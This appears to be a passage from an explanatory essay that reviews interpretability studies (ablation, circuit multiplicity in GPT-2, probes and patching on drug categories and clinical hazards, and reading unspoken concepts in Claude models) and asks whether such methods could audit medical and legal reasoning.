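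Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how ablation can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other countries, the margin hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they carried the capital's name or anything else specific to the country. A tester who zeroed neurons during a diagnosis could similarly mistake neurons the model needs in general for neurons that represent a medical step.

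### When analysts choose different settings

Researchers looking for a circuit must make many technical choices, such as how to remove a component and how to measure the effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how far these choices determine the result. The study used GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary".

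Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour arises in early layers, and the next most common was that it arises in late ones.

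The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured

overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

and found a median of 4%. Part of the disagreement came from differences in size, since some settings select far larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and asked only about early, middle or late layers, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time. Random circuits of the same size would have differed more often, at 38.2%, so the method does find something real.

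Mahale argues that these circuits are not one mechanism described in different words, because they also behaved differently. Agreement in their behaviour had a kappa of 0.015, which is almost exactly chance. Two circuits that both reproduced the model's behaviour would have to agree with each other most of the time, so many of these circuits are probably poor accounts of it, and the result doesn't show that GPT-2 has thousands of pathways. When researchers report different routes, some of those routes may be wrong.

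The study covers one model and one task, and its claims are about layers and sizes. A claim such as "the model relied on ketones" might be more or less stable than those. An auditor could use the study's method to test such a claim, repeating the analysis with other reasonable settings and reporting how often the claim holds.

### Drug groups that span several tokens

A bridge entity usually becomes readable at a predictable place, such as the last token of the phrase that describes it, but medical categories may be harder to locate. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how two Llama-based models, one of them trained further on medical text, represent groups of drugs.

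They asked which of two compounds belongs to a group. Ergotamine, for example, is the right answer if the question asks for a vasoconstrictor, which narrows blood vessels. If the question asks for a bronchoconstrictor, which narrows the airways, the right answer is the other option. The researchers ran the second version with activity from the first and measured how far this restored the original answer:

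effect = (patched score − second version's score) ÷ (first version's score − second version's score)

The effect measures how much patching restores the model's preference for one option over the other, with 1 meaning full restoration. Patching had a strong effect in about the first ten layers, and the effect was strongest at tokens in the middle of the group's name. When the researchers patched ten layers at a time, the largest effect averaged 0.76 at the group's name and 0.80 at the end of the prompt. Patching the last token of the group's name had much less effect. Mo and colleagues, by contrast, had found a strong effect at the last token of a drug's name, so a tester can't assume that the same position works for every medical term.

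Khwaja and colleagues also trained probes to tell two opposite groups apart, such as drugs that activate certain adrenaline receptors and drugs that block them. Probes that used the summed activity of all tokens in the group's name were almost perfect, while probes that used one token at a time did much worse. The researchers conclude that the meaning of a drug group is spread across tokens.

A simpler explanation is that the probe relied on the wording of the group names, "adrenergic alpha-agonists" and "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". A probe given the whole name can use the different endings, which aren't available to a probe given only a token from "adrenergic". The summed probe was already perfect on the activity that enters the first layer, before the model has combined the tokens, as one would expect if it relied on wording. A better test would train the probe on some pairs of opposites,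 such as stimulants and depressants, and test it on others whose names share no words with them.

The patching result is more useful because it shows that the answer depended on activity at those tokens. But it concerns the name of a category that was in the prompt, which is easier to find than an unwritten mechanism such as "this drug will let simvastatin build up".

### Hazards that a probe could read

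If a model's answer is wrong but its activations contain the right intermediate step, a researcher might hope to correct the answer by strengthening that step. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. The models had to recognise which patients needed urgent attention.

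Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, but a probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982. This is the probability that the probe rates a random hazardous case above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model's activations encode and what it outputs.

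That figure overstates the gap. It is a ranking score minus a detection rate, and these are different quantities. The researchers also counted detections by searching the answers for keywords, and they report that a refined search raises the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%.

The probe may also have relied on a shortcut. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, so a probe that recognised only the source of a case would score about 0.83. High accuracy within each half would be better evidence that the activations represent danger.

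The researchers then tried several ways to correct the missed hazards. They also used Steerling-8B, a model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts that users can turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard features to the level of detected cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
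| Qwen: strong push at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: strong push at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The pushes moved the activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. They helped somewhat, but even the better one left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected. The researchers also derived both directions from the same cases they tried to correct. In Steerling, suppressing hazard concepts should have made detection worse. Instead, it corrected some misses, but no better than suppressing random concepts did, which suggests that it merely disturbed the model.

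These failures don't settle whether Qwen uses the information that the probe found. The model may not use it to produce the answer, or may use it along several pathways, so that changing one has little effect. Basu and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for the 20 features, and suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But about 1,455 features were active at each token, so altering 20 may have been too small a change to matter. To choose between these explanations, researchers could remove the hazard information at every layer and see whether the model then misses hazards it used to detect.

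### Steps that newer models don't write down

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a method that reads unspoken intermediate concepts without a separate probe for each one. It relies on the model's own vocabulary. The researchers measured how a small change in the activity at each layer affects the tokens that the model produces then or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. Apart from a rescaling step, the reading is

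token scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, J converts it into its average effect on the last layer, and W turns that effect into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say at some point. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that such words can describe.

One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was readable in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, replacements like this produced the answer that fits the new entity in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers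 than replacing the answer, so the concept was not just the answer in another form.

The study also shows that a concept can be readable but irrelevant to the answer. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in each task, but only some of the tasks depended on it. The model must have used another representation of the language for the rest.

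A step can also be missing from the J-space even though the model uses it. When the model continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke its own lines in the right place, which requires information about their length. Yet numbers appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked about the length.

Anthropic reports that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A model that has thoroughly learned that clarithromycin is dangerous with simvastatin may therefore recall the pair without the enzyme becoming readable there, much as the cardiologist goes straight from swollen ankles to a diuretic. The enzyme's absence would not show whether the association was sound.

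The basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, such as "spider", although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. It does not cover "reasonable care", which has at least two words, or "the liver is turning fatty acids into ketones", which is a whole proposition.

### The missing studies of legal reasoning

No published study seems to trace a legal rule or standard through a language model's internal computation and test whether the answer depends on it. The nearest work is on human rights cases. Xu and colleagues and Namazov and colleagues estimated which words most influenced a prediction, and T.Y.S.S and colleagues trained a system to discard misleading cues from its internal activity. None of these studies identifies a step such as "the claim is out of time" and then changes it inside the model.

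The investor's claim against her auditors would be a reasonable place to start. A researcher could write many versions with different names, dates and wording, and train probes to detect whether the claim is late and whether the auditors owed a duty. The researcher could then take a version where the claim is late and the auditors owed no duty, and patch in the activity for "in time", then the activity for "duty owed", then both. If the model uses both grounds, only the joint patch should change its answer from dismissing the claim to letting it proceed.

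The same approach would avoid the need for unrealistic cases, such as a patient with fruity breath but normal blood results, because a researcher could leave the case unchanged and suppress the model's activity for the blood results. But the researcher would have to suppress it everywhere the model represents those results, since an incomplete ablation would leave part of the other route working.

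Reasonable care would be much harder to study. A researcher could look for activity that represents the cost of a precaution and the probability of harm, raise or lower each, and check whether the prediction moves in the right direction. For the wet supermarket floor, a higher cost of putting out a sign should make a finding of carelessness less likely. Even if every prediction moved as expected, this would show only that the model responds to two of the circumstances, not that it gives them acceptable weight, because competent judges differ on how much weight is acceptable.
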